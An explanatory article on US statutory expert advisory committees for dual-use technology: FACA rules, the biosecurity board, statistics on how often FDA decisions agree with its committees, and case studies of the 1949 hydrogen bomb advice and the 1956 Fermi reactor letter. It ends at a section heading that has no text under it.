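# What statutory expert advisory bodies have achieved on dual-use technology decisions

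## What is a statutory expert advisory body?

A statutory expert advisory body is a committee of specialists that advises officials on a defined subject and is required by an act of a legislature. Most of its members come from outside government. Governments have relied on such bodies since the 1940s, first for nuclear weapons and reactors and later for genetic engineering, dangerous pathogens, encryption and artificial intelligence. These fields are all dual-use, meaning that the research or technology can be used for both good and harm. The United States has the longest documented record of such committees. Since 1972, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) has set the rules for creating and running most of them.

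### Dual-use research and the case for outside advice

The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. In biology, a standard example is the genome of a disease-causing microbe. Shea (2007) told Congress in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* that the sequence can help scientists develop countermeasures against the microbe, but that a hostile reader could use it to make the microbe more dangerous or to make a harmless species virulent. A computing example is the biological design tool, which is software, often an AI model, that helps researchers design or modify molecules and organisms. A tool that speeds up work on a vaccine might also help someone design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the government asked its biosecurity board to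 find ways to reduce the risk from such models while keeping as much of their benefit as possible.

The definition of dual-use research determines how much research a committee has to review, and some definitions are much broader than others. The biosecurity board's 2004 charter, which Shea quotes, covered legitimate biological research that "may be misused" to threaten public health or national security. Read literally, that includes a large part of microbiology. A Senate bill in the 118th U.S. Congress (2023–2024) was narrower. It covered research that could reasonably be expected to produce something that could be misused directly or with minor changes, and only where the threat would be significant and its consequences broad.

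Officials turn to outsiders because the people who understand a new technique well enough to judge its risks mostly work in the laboratories and companies developing it. Congress gave a similar justification in FACA, where it found committees a useful source of "expert advice, ideas, and diverse opinions" (current text in United States Code, *Federal Advisory Committees*, 2023). Officials also have a political motive, according to Shea, because advice from several camps can reduce the friction that security rules cause between the agencies that fund research and the scientists who depend on the money. But the most knowledgeable experts often have a stake in the answer. This creates a risk of capture, in which a committee comes to serve the interests of researchers, companies, the appointing official or another group instead of its public task.

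### Statutory and discretionary committees

A statutory committee is one that an act of a legislature requires. An official or a president creates a discretionary committee by charter or order, and the same authority can abolish it. Executive orders in 1993 and 2019, for example, told agencies to close about a third of their discretionary committees but could not close statutory ones, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024). They count 1,021 federal advisory committees in fiscal year 2023, of which 58 percent were required by statute and 3 percent by presidential directive.

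Official usage is slightly different. The current federal rule on committees, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), classes a committee created by presidential directive as "non-discretionary" because no agency head can end it. But a president can, so in terms of how secure it is from abolition, it belongs with the discretionary committees. The rule also classes a committee as discretionary if Congress permitted but did not require an agency to set it up.

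A committee can also move from one category to the other, as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) did after eighteen years. The NSABB advises the US government on dual-use research in the life sciences. The Department of Health and Human Services announced its creation on March 4, 2004 (HHS 2004). Its legal basis was section 222 of the Public Health Service Act, which gives the health secretary a general power to appoint advisory committees.

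Congress first mentioned the board in law on December 19, 2006, in section 205 of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. That section, reproduced in the United States Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, required the board to advise, when the secretary asked, on training for workers in maximum-containment laboratories and on the number of such laboratories the country needs. It assumed that the board already existed and did not require anyone to maintain it. The department seems to have read it that way too. HHS's *NSABB Charter*, in a version archived in January 2009, still cites only section 222 as the board's authority. HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2016) describes the board as "Authorized by" both provisions.

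The NSABB counts as a statutory committee from December 29, 2022, not from 2006. Section 2313 of a large spending act passed on that date, Public Law 117-328, provided that the secretary "shall establish" the board, and the charter filed in April 2024 accordingly begins "Required by". The board's new mission was to apply only after it had finished the work already under way.

Congress made the board mandatory in 2022, but the board's 2024 charter planned for less money and staff than its 2016 charter. Estimated running costs fell from $274,900 to $147,127 a year, and staff support fell from 1.5 to 0.2 person-years. These are planning estimates, not records of spending. The 2022 act also set no minimum number of members or meetings. Both charters allow up to 25 voting members, but the roster on the NIH page lists five.

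### Advice and binding decisions

Under FACA, committees exist "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. The president or another federal officer decides any matter a committee considers. FACA does not apply to "operational" bodies, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as those that mainly make or carry out government decisions.

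Some officials must wait for a committee's report before deciding but need not follow it, an arrangement that falls between plain advice and a binding decision. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews the safety of nuclear reactors, has had this role since 1957. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) once had it for certain genetic engineering experiments, but under NIH's own guidelines rather than an act of Congress. An agency can rewrite its own guidelines, and in August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing these entirely.

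### The life of a committee under FACA

Congress passed FACA after a House inquiry in 1970 found that advisory committees had multiplied without common rules. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, senators also worried that committees working out of public view could sway officials against the public interest. Most of FACA's procedures address one of these two concerns.

A committee starts with a charter, a short document that gives its purpose, duties, expected costs and the official to whom it reports. The committee may not meet until the agency has filed the charter with, among others, the relevant committees of the Senate and House. For a discretionary committee, the agency head must first show in writing to the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees across the government, that the committee is essential and that the information it would provide is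 not available elsewhere in government. A statutory committee doesn't need this justification because Congress has already decided that it is needed.

The charter lasts two years, and an official who wants to keep a discretionary committee must renew it before then. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Advisory Committee; Science Board to the Food and Drug Administration; Renewal* (2026), for example, extends the Science Board to June 2028 on the commissioner's finding that this serves the public interest. Congress can give a statutory committee a longer life or exempt it from the two-year limit, but the committee still needs a new charter every two years. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that if none is approved, GSA treats the committee as administratively inactive, which means it still exists in law but cannot conduct business. An official can therefore stop a statutory committee's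 work without repealing the law that created it, which is relevant to the terminations of 2025 and 2026.

Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, the agency head picks the members, and they serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. On paper, two provisions limit the choice. The balance rule requires a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and of the functions the committee is to perform. The second provision requires safeguards so that the advice will not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". The act has no test for either, and litigants have fought over the balance rule in court. The second provision has an obvious weakness, because the official whose influence it is meant to contain also selects the members and can usually dismiss them.

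That official's agency also controls when the committee meets. Each committee has a designated federal officer, a government employee who must call or approve every meeting and attend all of it. The officer can adjourn a meeting if they determine that the public interest requires it. The officer also approves the agenda, except for committees that advise the president, so most committees cannot formally take up a question the agency wants to avoid. The biosecurity board's officer is an NIH employee, and NIH funds much of the research on which the board advises.

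The agency must announce a meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least seven days ahead. The minimum was 15 days until GSA replaced the earlier rule in December 2025. Meetings are open by default, and anyone may submit a written statement. To close all or part of a meeting, the agency head must give written reasons that fit an exemption in the Government in the Sunshine Act, the open-meetings law. A committee that holds closed meetings must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. Open meetings are harder to hold on dual-use subjects because members may need to discuss details that could help an attacker. The biosecurity board's 2016 charter required every member to hold a security clearance of Secret or higher, but its 2024 charter does not.

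Working groups do much of the drafting. Those that report only to their parent committee are largely exempt from the open-meeting rules, and the biosecurity board's early groups met in closed session. The full committee must then deliberate on what the groups produce. FACA sets no quorum or voting procedure, so these come from the charter or the founding statute. On the biosecurity board, a quorum is a majority of the appointed voting members. Members with a conflict of interest on a matter recuse themselves and are left out of the quorum count. Votes on recommendations are public unless the meeting is closed.

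After the vote, the committee usually sends a report to the agency, though FACA does not require one. The agency may adopt the advice, reject it or do nothing. FACA requires a response only to advice for the president. Within a year of a public report containing such advice, the president or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Stuessy and Marchsteiner point out that FACA imposes no similar duty for advice to a department or agency. Most of the bodies that matter for dual-use technology give advice of this kind, so the recipient may lawfully not respond, leaving no official record of whether anyone considered the advice.

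Some influential expert groups work outside this procedure. FACA exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency, and only one special section of it applies to committees that the National Academy of Sciences convenes. The recommendation to create a biosecurity board came from an Academies committee.

### Types of member

Most scientific advisers serve as special government employees, temporary officials, paid or unpaid, who work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. They must exercise their own judgment and disclose their finances. FACA has no conflict-of-interest rules of its own, but these members are subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest statute that applies to federal employees generally, as ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* explains. Other members are representatives, who speak for an outside group such as an industry or a labor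 union. Agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest because the government expects them to be partial. Many committees also have ex officio members, who serve because they hold a federal post. On the biosecurity board, ex officio members have no vote.

A member's label determines which biases the agency examines, but it does not always match the kind of seat the member fills. The biosecurity board's 2016 charter lists "Industry Perspective" among the kinds of expertise it seeks, but specifies that no voting member serves as a representative. ASPR's *National Biodefense Science Board Charter*, refiled in August 2026, covers a separate statutory committee on biological and other threats. It reserves four of 13 voting seats for people "representing" the pharmaceutical, biotechnology and device industries and four for people representing academia, yet makes all 13 members special government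 employees, who owe the government independent judgment. In its autumn 2026 call for applicants, *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*, ASPR accordingly asks for financial disclosures and a three-year commitment without pay.

### The main bodies compared

The committees in the table differ most in their legal basis and in whether an official must hear from them before acting. The two nuclear committees are older than FACA. The table includes FDA's many product committees because they vote on specific questions that the agency then decides. One of them, the Blood Products Advisory Committee, is discretionary and has a charter that runs to May 2028, according to AABB's *FDA Renews Blood Products Advisory Committee Charter Through 2028* (2026).

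| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Advises | Must any decision wait for its advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee (nuclear weapons and research) | 1946 | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | No |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | 1953 | Agency decision; statute since 1957 | Atomic Energy Commission, later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes, power reactor licenses, under the 1957 act |
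| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | 1974 | Departmental charter | Director of NIH | Formerly, for certain experiments, under NIH guidelines |
| FDA product committees | Various years | Often departmental charter | Commissioner of Food and Drugs | No |
| Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board (now the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board) | 1988 | Computer Security Act of 1987 | Commerce Department and its standards institute | No |
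| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity | 2004 | Departmental charter; statute since 2022 | Health secretary, director of NIH, other agencies | No |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | 2018 | Defense authorization act; temporary | President and Congress | No |
| National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee | 2021 | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | President and the National AI Initiative Office | No |

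## How can one tell whether a committee's advice changed a decision?

Advice changes a decision when the government does something it would not have done without the advice. Nobody can observe what the government would otherwise have done, so any claim about a committee's influence rests on indirect evidence. Four tests can provide that evidence, some of it stronger than the rest.

### Four tests of influence

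- Agreement: the agency did what the committee recommended. This test needs only the recommendation and the decision, but it is weak because the agency may have planned to do the same thing anyway.
- Adoption: the agency took up a recommendation that it had not already favored. To apply this test, one needs a record of what officials wanted before the committee reported, such as a staff analysis or a draft rule.
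- Timing and options: the advice led officials to decide sooner or later than they would have, or it added or removed a choice. A committee can pass this test even if it loses on the main question.
- Outside uptake: Congress, a scientific journal, a foreign government or some other body acted on the advice, whether or not the agency did.

These tests can give different results. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against its committee's recommendation, so the committee's advice failed the agreement and adoption tests. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the agency, reports that the approval drew strong criticism and led to a congressional inquiry. This response is some evidence that people outside the agency took up the committee's advice, although the inquiry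 also had other causes.

### Why agreement alone proves little

Suppose an agency decides 100 cases. In 90 of them, its staff and its committee favor the same outcome, and the agency chooses it. In the other 10 they differ, and the agency follows the committee in 4 and the staff in 6. The agency has agreed with its committee 94 percent of the time, but the committee's advice changed only 4 decisions, assuming the agency would otherwise have followed its staff.

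Let *d* be the share of cases in which staff and committee differ, and *w* the share of those that the committee wins. The rate of agreement between the committee's advice and the final decisions is 1 − *d*(1 − *w*), while the share of decisions changed is *d* × *w*. When *d* is 10 percent, agreement ranges from 90 percent if the committee never wins to 100 percent if it always does. A committee that differs from the staff more often can have more influence despite a lower rate of agreement. If it differs in 40 of 100 cases and wins 20, agreement is 80 percent, but its advice has changed 20 decisions.

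The figure of 4 may be too low or too high. Staff who expect the committee to object may change their position before the meeting, in which case the committee also influenced some of the 90 easy cases. In some of the 4 cases, the agency may have sided with the committee for another reason, such as new data.

### Agreement at the FDA

The best numbers come from the FDA's drug committees, because they vote in public on similar questions and researchers can look up what the agency then did. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, *Milbank Quarterly*, 2019) covers 376 meetings from 2008 through 2015 at which committees voted on medical products. The FDA's final action went against the committee in 22 percent of cases, and in three quarters of those the agency was stricter than its advisers. Disagreement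 was more likely when the committee was divided, but it was not associated with media coverage, public testimony or members' conflicts of interest.

Much of this disagreement arose because the agency did not act quickly. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, counts 62 decisions that were stricter than the committee's advice and 21 that were more lenient. Of the stricter decisions, 48 concerned new products that the committee had supported, and 29 of those products later won approval. Of the more lenient ones, 12 concerned safety measures, such as a new warning, that the committee wanted and the agency had not taken within a year.

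*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 through 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with a later FDA action, 262 (88 percent) matched it. For votes on new drugs, the researchers checked the outcome both one year after the vote and on November 30, 2022.

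| Votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approved after a yes vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| FDA did not approve after a no vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall agreement | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |

The later column leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced. Overall agreement hardly changes between the two dates, but the direction of disagreement reverses. After one year, the FDA was the stricter party in 73 percent of disagreements, close to the Milbank figure. By the end of 2022, it was the more lenient party in 80 percent, because it had kept approving drugs from both groups. The two studies seem to differ on whether the agency is more cautious than its advisers, probably mostly because the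 researchers waited different lengths of time.

An approval after a no vote may be what the advisers wanted. In one case Daval and colleagues describe, a committee voted to defer approval of a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until trial results were available, and the FDA waited for those results before approving it. But the FDA approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, without waiting for the results the advisers had asked to see. After a no vote, the agency seldom called the committee back to consider new evidence.

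Other counts give similar rates. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the FDA's action within a year matched the committee's recommendation for 85 percent of 88 meetings. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) reports that, according to the government's database of advisory committees, the FDA followed 84 percent of recommendations fully and another 10 percent in part.

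### From agreement to influence

Daval and colleagues give three possible reasons for the high agreement. Advisers may persuade the agency, they may correctly predict what it was already going to do, or the agency may organize the committee to favor the decision it wants. Only persuasion counts as influence under the adoption test. Neither their study nor the Milbank one compared votes with what FDA staff had favored beforehand, so neither provides the *d* and *w* used in the worked example.

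Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a committee voted yes and 700 days after it voted no. The votes may have affected the timing, but weak trial results could also have caused both the no votes and the longer waits. A company with weak results might have needed to run another trial whatever the committee said.

Lavertu and Weimer (2011), in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, used statistical models of FDA drug and device decisions from 1997 through 2006 to try to isolate the effect of the advice. A larger share of yes votes raised the probability that the FDA would approve a drug and shortened the time between the meeting and the approval. Forrest and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of what besides trial data affects FDA approvals, and this paper was the only one designed to estimate the influence of committee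 votes. They caution that few of the 15 accounted for the clinical evidence behind each drug. Strong evidence would sway both the committee and the agency, so the votes themselves may have less effect than such models suggest.

A committee can also be influential and wrong. Canen and Iaryczower used meeting transcripts from 2007 to 2020 and a model of how members learn from discussion to estimate how likely each of 15 FDA committees was to recommend correctly. The probability was above 80 percent for seven committees and below 50 percent for four. Cutting the time for discussion generally made the recommendations much less accurate. These estimates depend on the model, but they suggest that the meetings add something to the documents members read in advance.

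### How the FDA used its committees in 2025 and 2026

These agreement rates cover only the questions that the FDA chose to put to a committee, and it has been asking fewer of them. Daval and colleagues found that the drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that all the agency's committees together held 38 meetings in 2024 and 14 in 2025. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports a fall from 41 meeting days to 15 between those years, counting a joint meeting once for each committee.

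Officials defended the change on grounds of cost and speed. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed", as quoted in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Some companies lost meetings they had prepared for. Lawrence reports that the FDA told Sydnexis, which was developing a myopia treatment, to prepare for a September meeting, withdrew the request in August after the company had spent millions preparing, and rejected the product in October. Agreement rates omit cases like this because no committee voted.

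The FDA also disagreed more often with the committees it did consult, going against 3 of 7 votes in 2025, compared with 16 percent of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend. If the true rate were still 16 percent, three or more disagreements in seven votes would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time.

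In place of some committee meetings, the FDA held what it calls expert panels, which Public Citizen describes as operating outside FACA. It had held six by February 2026. Joseph Ross Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, two of the researchers behind the 2023 study, argue that the panels may violate the act (Craven 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*). Commissioner Marty Makary handpicked the 12 experts for a panel on hormone therapy for menopause, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*. The panel recommended removing the drugs' boxed warnings, and the FDA later removed most of them. This agreement is poor evidence that the panel influenced the decision if Makary chose people whose views he already shared.

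A July 2026 vote on peptides is harder to classify. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that the agency's advisers narrowly recommended lifting restrictions imposed three years earlier, when safety concerns led the FDA to bar specialized pharmacies from making four of these compounds. If the agency follows this advice, it will reverse its published position after a committee vote, which looks like adoption. But Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. already favored the products, and the panel included experts who promote them, according to *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026). The adoption test should therefore compare the decision with what the officials in charge wanted when they sought the advice, even if the agency's published policy was different.

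The agency's attitude may be changing again. On September 30, the FDA announced a drive to recruit members for all advisory committees with vacancies, calling the committees a "cornerstone" of its regulatory process (FDA, 2026). Makary had resigned in May, and Acting Commissioner Kyle Diamantas launched the drive. Diamantas submitted a resignation effective December 4, and HHS named Sara Brenner to replace him (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

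### What committees do besides advise

Political scientists have proposed several reasons for convening a committee that apply even if no one learns from it. One is that an agency facing a controversial choice can gain legitimacy by pointing to independent experts who support it. Lavertu and Weimer call this "political cover," according to Forrest and colleagues. The FDA has cited favorable votes when defending decisions such as its authorization of a COVID-19 vaccine for children. Some FDA staff told Lawrence that the agency had at times held unnecessary meetings for this purpose.

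The FDA may consult committees both for information and for political cover. Lavertu and Weimer found that it consulted them more often when a drug was new and when its own capacity was limited, as one would expect if it wanted information. It also consulted them more often when the political stakes were high, which is consistent with seeking cover.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whose 2010 history of the FDA Forrest and colleagues reviewed, explains much of the agency's conduct by its concern for its reputation. He argues that committees and public hearings help the agency resist political pressure and keep its credibility with scientists, Congress and the public. Legitimacy can give a committee power, because an agency that benefits from its endorsement loses credibility by overruling it. But the agency can avoid that risk by not consulting the committee. Forrest and colleagues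 suggest that the fall in consultations may reflect such selective use. If so, some of the agreement between the FDA and its committees in these studies results from the agency's choice of which cases to refer.

Referring a question to a committee can also delay a decision, because an official who does not want to decide can wait for the report and still appear to be acting. Lavertu and Weimer found that consultation did not lengthen FDA drug reviews, but they could examine this only for products that won approval, and the FDA works to review deadlines. Delay is easier where an agency has no deadline, as is common in dual-use policy.

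### Why dual-use advice is harder to count

Few dual-use committees produce enough comparable decisions for such statistics. A committee on pathogens or encryption may issue only a few major reports in a decade, each with several recommendations on different subjects and no yes-or-no vote. If an agency followed 8 of 10 recommendations, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 44 to 97 percent. A minor change of wording would also count as much in this calculation as a halt to a research program.

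Secrecy hides much of the evidence. The FDA closed only two of the 409 drug meetings to the public, and Daval and colleagues could not classify the subject of either. When advice concerns nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens, the recommendation, the decision and the officials' earlier position may all be secret, and nobody can apply the adoption test without knowing the earlier position.

The advice may also reflect what officials will accept. Members who expect a refusal can soften or drop a recommendation, and under FACA the agency usually approves the agenda. As a result, decisions match the advice more often, even though the committee has no more influence. Officials may also abandon a plan because they expect the committee to attack it, in which case the committee has influenced the decision without making a recommendation that can be counted.

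For these decisions, historians have a practical alternative: they can reconstruct individual cases from dated documents, as Carpenter did with the FDA's archives. They compare what officials favored before the advice with what they did afterward, then look for other causes of any change, such as an accident, a new president or pressure from Congress. A single case cannot show how often committees influence decisions, but a memo showing that officials changed a plan because of a committee's objection is better evidence of influence than a high rate of agreement between advice and decisions.

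## What did expert advisers achieve on nuclear weapons and reactors?

Two early nuclear committees left enough dated letters and reports to reconstruct what their advice achieved. Both advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the five-member civilian agency that ran American nuclear weapons work from 1947 and licensed private reactors from 1954. The General Advisory Committee opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, but President Truman decided to go ahead with the bomb three months later. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards doubted the safety of a planned reactor near Detroit in 1956. The AEC approved construction anyway, and Congress responded by giving the committee legal powers that it still has.

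### The hydrogen bomb report of 1949

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the General Advisory Committee to advise the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on "scientific and technical matters relating to materials, production, and research and development" (quoted in Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*). The president appointed its nine members. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, was chairman until 1952. The other members in 1949 were the physicists Enrico Fermi, I. I. Rabi and Lee DuBridge, the chemists James Conant and Glenn Seaborg, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, and Oliver Buckley and Hartley Rowe from industry. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the physical sciences dominated the committee so completely that the AEC soon saw the need for a separate advisory committee on the life sciences.

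The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials, among them AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss, then pressed for an all-out effort to build the "Super", a bomb that would get much of its energy from fusing light atomic nuclei. The AEC asked its advisers whether it was making appropriate progress in national defense. They met on October 29 and 30 and heard from, among others, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the AEC's intelligence staff. Seaborg, who was in Europe, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the prospect of a large effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should refrain from one.

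In its October 30 report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. The eight members present nevertheless agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that time. They also wanted the government to declassify enough about the weapon to allow a public statement of policy. They did not oppose nuclear arms in general, since they favored producing more fissile material and doing more work on tactical atomic weapons.

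They divided over how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon, and explained their reasons in two annexes:

- Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley and Oppenheimer wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it. They argued that its destructive power had no practical limit, so it could become a "weapon of genocide", and that this danger outweighed any military advantage. By holding back, the United States could set an example of restraint in war. If the Soviets built the bomb anyway, the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.
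- Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon in stronger terms, as "an evil thing considered in any light". But they made American restraint depend on the Soviet response. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge against developing such weapons, and they thought that outsiders could probably detect a test that broke it.

Neither group relied on a claim that the bomb would fail. This made their advice easier to reject, because Congress had set up the committee to give technical advice, and its technical estimate supported the case for trying to build the bomb. Its objections were moral and strategic, and Truman had other advisers with at least as strong a claim to be heard on those questions.

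### What reached Truman

The committee reported to the AEC, not to the president, so its argument reached Truman through a divided commission. Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed going ahead at that time. In his covering letter (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, Lilienthal told Truman that the AEC had not sent its memorandum to the secretaries of state or defense, and he enclosed two extra copies in case Truman wanted to send them. Truman could therefore decide who read the case against the bomb.

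Strauss wrote separately to Truman in November, recommending that the United States develop the bomb with the highest priority. So did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and thought it would be catastrophic if the Soviets got the weapon first. The Joint Chiefs argued that it would be intolerable for only the Soviets to have it, and in January 1950 they answered the advisers' objections in detail. Truman referred the matter to a special committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. On January 31, the committee recommended going ahead, although Lilienthal had reservations. Truman agreed after a meeting of a few minutes, at which he reportedly asked only whether the Soviets could build such a bomb.

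In his announcement that day, he directed the AEC to continue work on all types of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. The immediate task was to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible. In March he approved a more urgent program that included preparations for production.

The advice failed the tests of agreement and adoption. It may have delayed Truman's decision, which came four months after he announced the Soviet test, because officials spent part of that time on the advisers' objections. The special committee also recommended a wider review of national security policy, which Lilienthal had wanted. Outsiders could hardly have taken up the advice, since the report stayed secret until 1974. Most of the legislators who knew of the dispute sided with McMahon.

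Later work supported the advisers' caution more than their technical estimate. Calculations in 1950 indicated that the design they had considered would not work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach in early 1951, members of the committee supported pursuing it, and the United States tested it in November 1952. An all-out effort on the 1949 design might have wasted a lot of money, but the advisers had opposed it for other reasons.

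### The advice as evidence against Oppenheimer

In December 1953, the AEC's general manager sent Oppenheimer a list of charges that put his security clearance in question. Most concerned his past associations with Communists. One accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and of continuing to oppose it after Truman had decided to develop it. At the hearing the following spring, the AEC's lawyer questioned him about the advisers' report and how he had handled Seaborg's letter.

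Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, protested to the hearing board that Oppenheimer was being "pilloried because he had strong opinions, and had the temerity to express them" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's security clearance. The majority found his conduct on the hydrogen bomb disturbing and concluded that the work would have gone faster if he had supported it enthusiastically. This is some evidence that his opinion had influence, although the hearing was designed to examine what he had done wrong.

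The AEC upheld the result by four votes to one in June 1954. The majority, led by Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations and said it had not relied on his opinions about the bomb. The government vacated the decision in 2022. But an adviser in the 1950s could see that confidential advice, given at an agency's request, had become part of a case against the person who gave it. The 1946 act protected the committee's existence but did not protect its members from having their advice used against them.

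### The Fermi reactor letter of 1956

The AEC had created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 1953 by merging two older safety groups. In January 1956, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi plant at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. The plant would use a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, cooled by liquid sodium. Engineers had little experience with such reactors, and a small experimental one in Idaho had partially melted down two months earlier.

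The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had already been looking at the project for some time. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) refers to a July 1955 letter about the plant's "novel character". On June 6, 1956, the members wrote to the AEC that they had no facts or calculations clearly showing the reactor to be unsafe for the site, but they believed there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that it could operate there without public hazard. They asked for a larger program of experiments, leaving open the possibility that research would resolve the doubt.

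The AEC issued a construction permit on August 4, on the condition that the companies demonstrate the reactor's safety before operating it. Officials regarded the committee's letter as internal advice and refused to publish it. But Commissioner Thomas Murray had already told members of Congress about the committee's doubts, and Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee, demanded the letter. The AEC offered it to him only in confidence. Anderson already suspected that the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power was affecting its judgment as a regulator, and the refusal gave him an example.

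### Congress makes review compulsory

Congress acted in September 1957, in a law best known for limiting the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, the Price-Anderson Act. It made three changes to the committee's position:

- The committee became statutory, with up to 15 members appointed by the AEC for four-year terms.
- It had to review every application for a power reactor license, so the AEC could no longer choose which projects to refer.
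- Its report on each application had to go into the public record, except for classified material.

The AEC remained free to reject the advice. It could not avoid receiving it or keep an unclassified objection from the public.

The new procedure began almost immediately. *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)*, a report by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) dated November 5, 1957, covers a 60-megawatt test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio, and cites the amended section of the act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS 1957 Letter Reports* lists five letters from that autumn, addressed to the agency that had withheld the Fermi letter the year before.

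### The court case and the fuel melt

Labor unions challenged the Fermi permit, arguing that the AEC had to establish the reactor's safety before allowing construction. A federal appeals court agreed in 1960. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1961, holding that the AEC had to make a definitive safety finding only when it issued an operating license. It also held that the AEC did not need "compelling reasons" to permit a reactor near a large population center. Two justices dissented. One objection to the two-step system is that regulators will find it harder to refuse a license once a company has paid to build the reactor. The ruling allowed the AEC to let construction begin while the committee's doubts remained, without deciding whether those doubts were justified.

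By October 1962, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was reviewing an application to operate the Enrico Fermi 1 plant at up to 1 megawatt of heat, and it later approved operation. On October 5, 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and fuel in two assemblies melted. The plate was part of a safety feature added late in the design. Operators shut the reactor down, and no abnormal release of radioactivity reached the public. The committee reviewed the plans for a restart, and a subcommittee met at the site, according to its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). The plant ran again in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

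The accident only partly vindicated the letter. It supported the committee's general point that people understood this kind of reactor too poorly in 1956 to be confident of its safety. But the members had not predicted a loose plate, and the public hazard they feared did not occur. They had also approved operation before the accident, after years of further research, so the accident counts against their later confidence.

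### Influence on licensing since 1957

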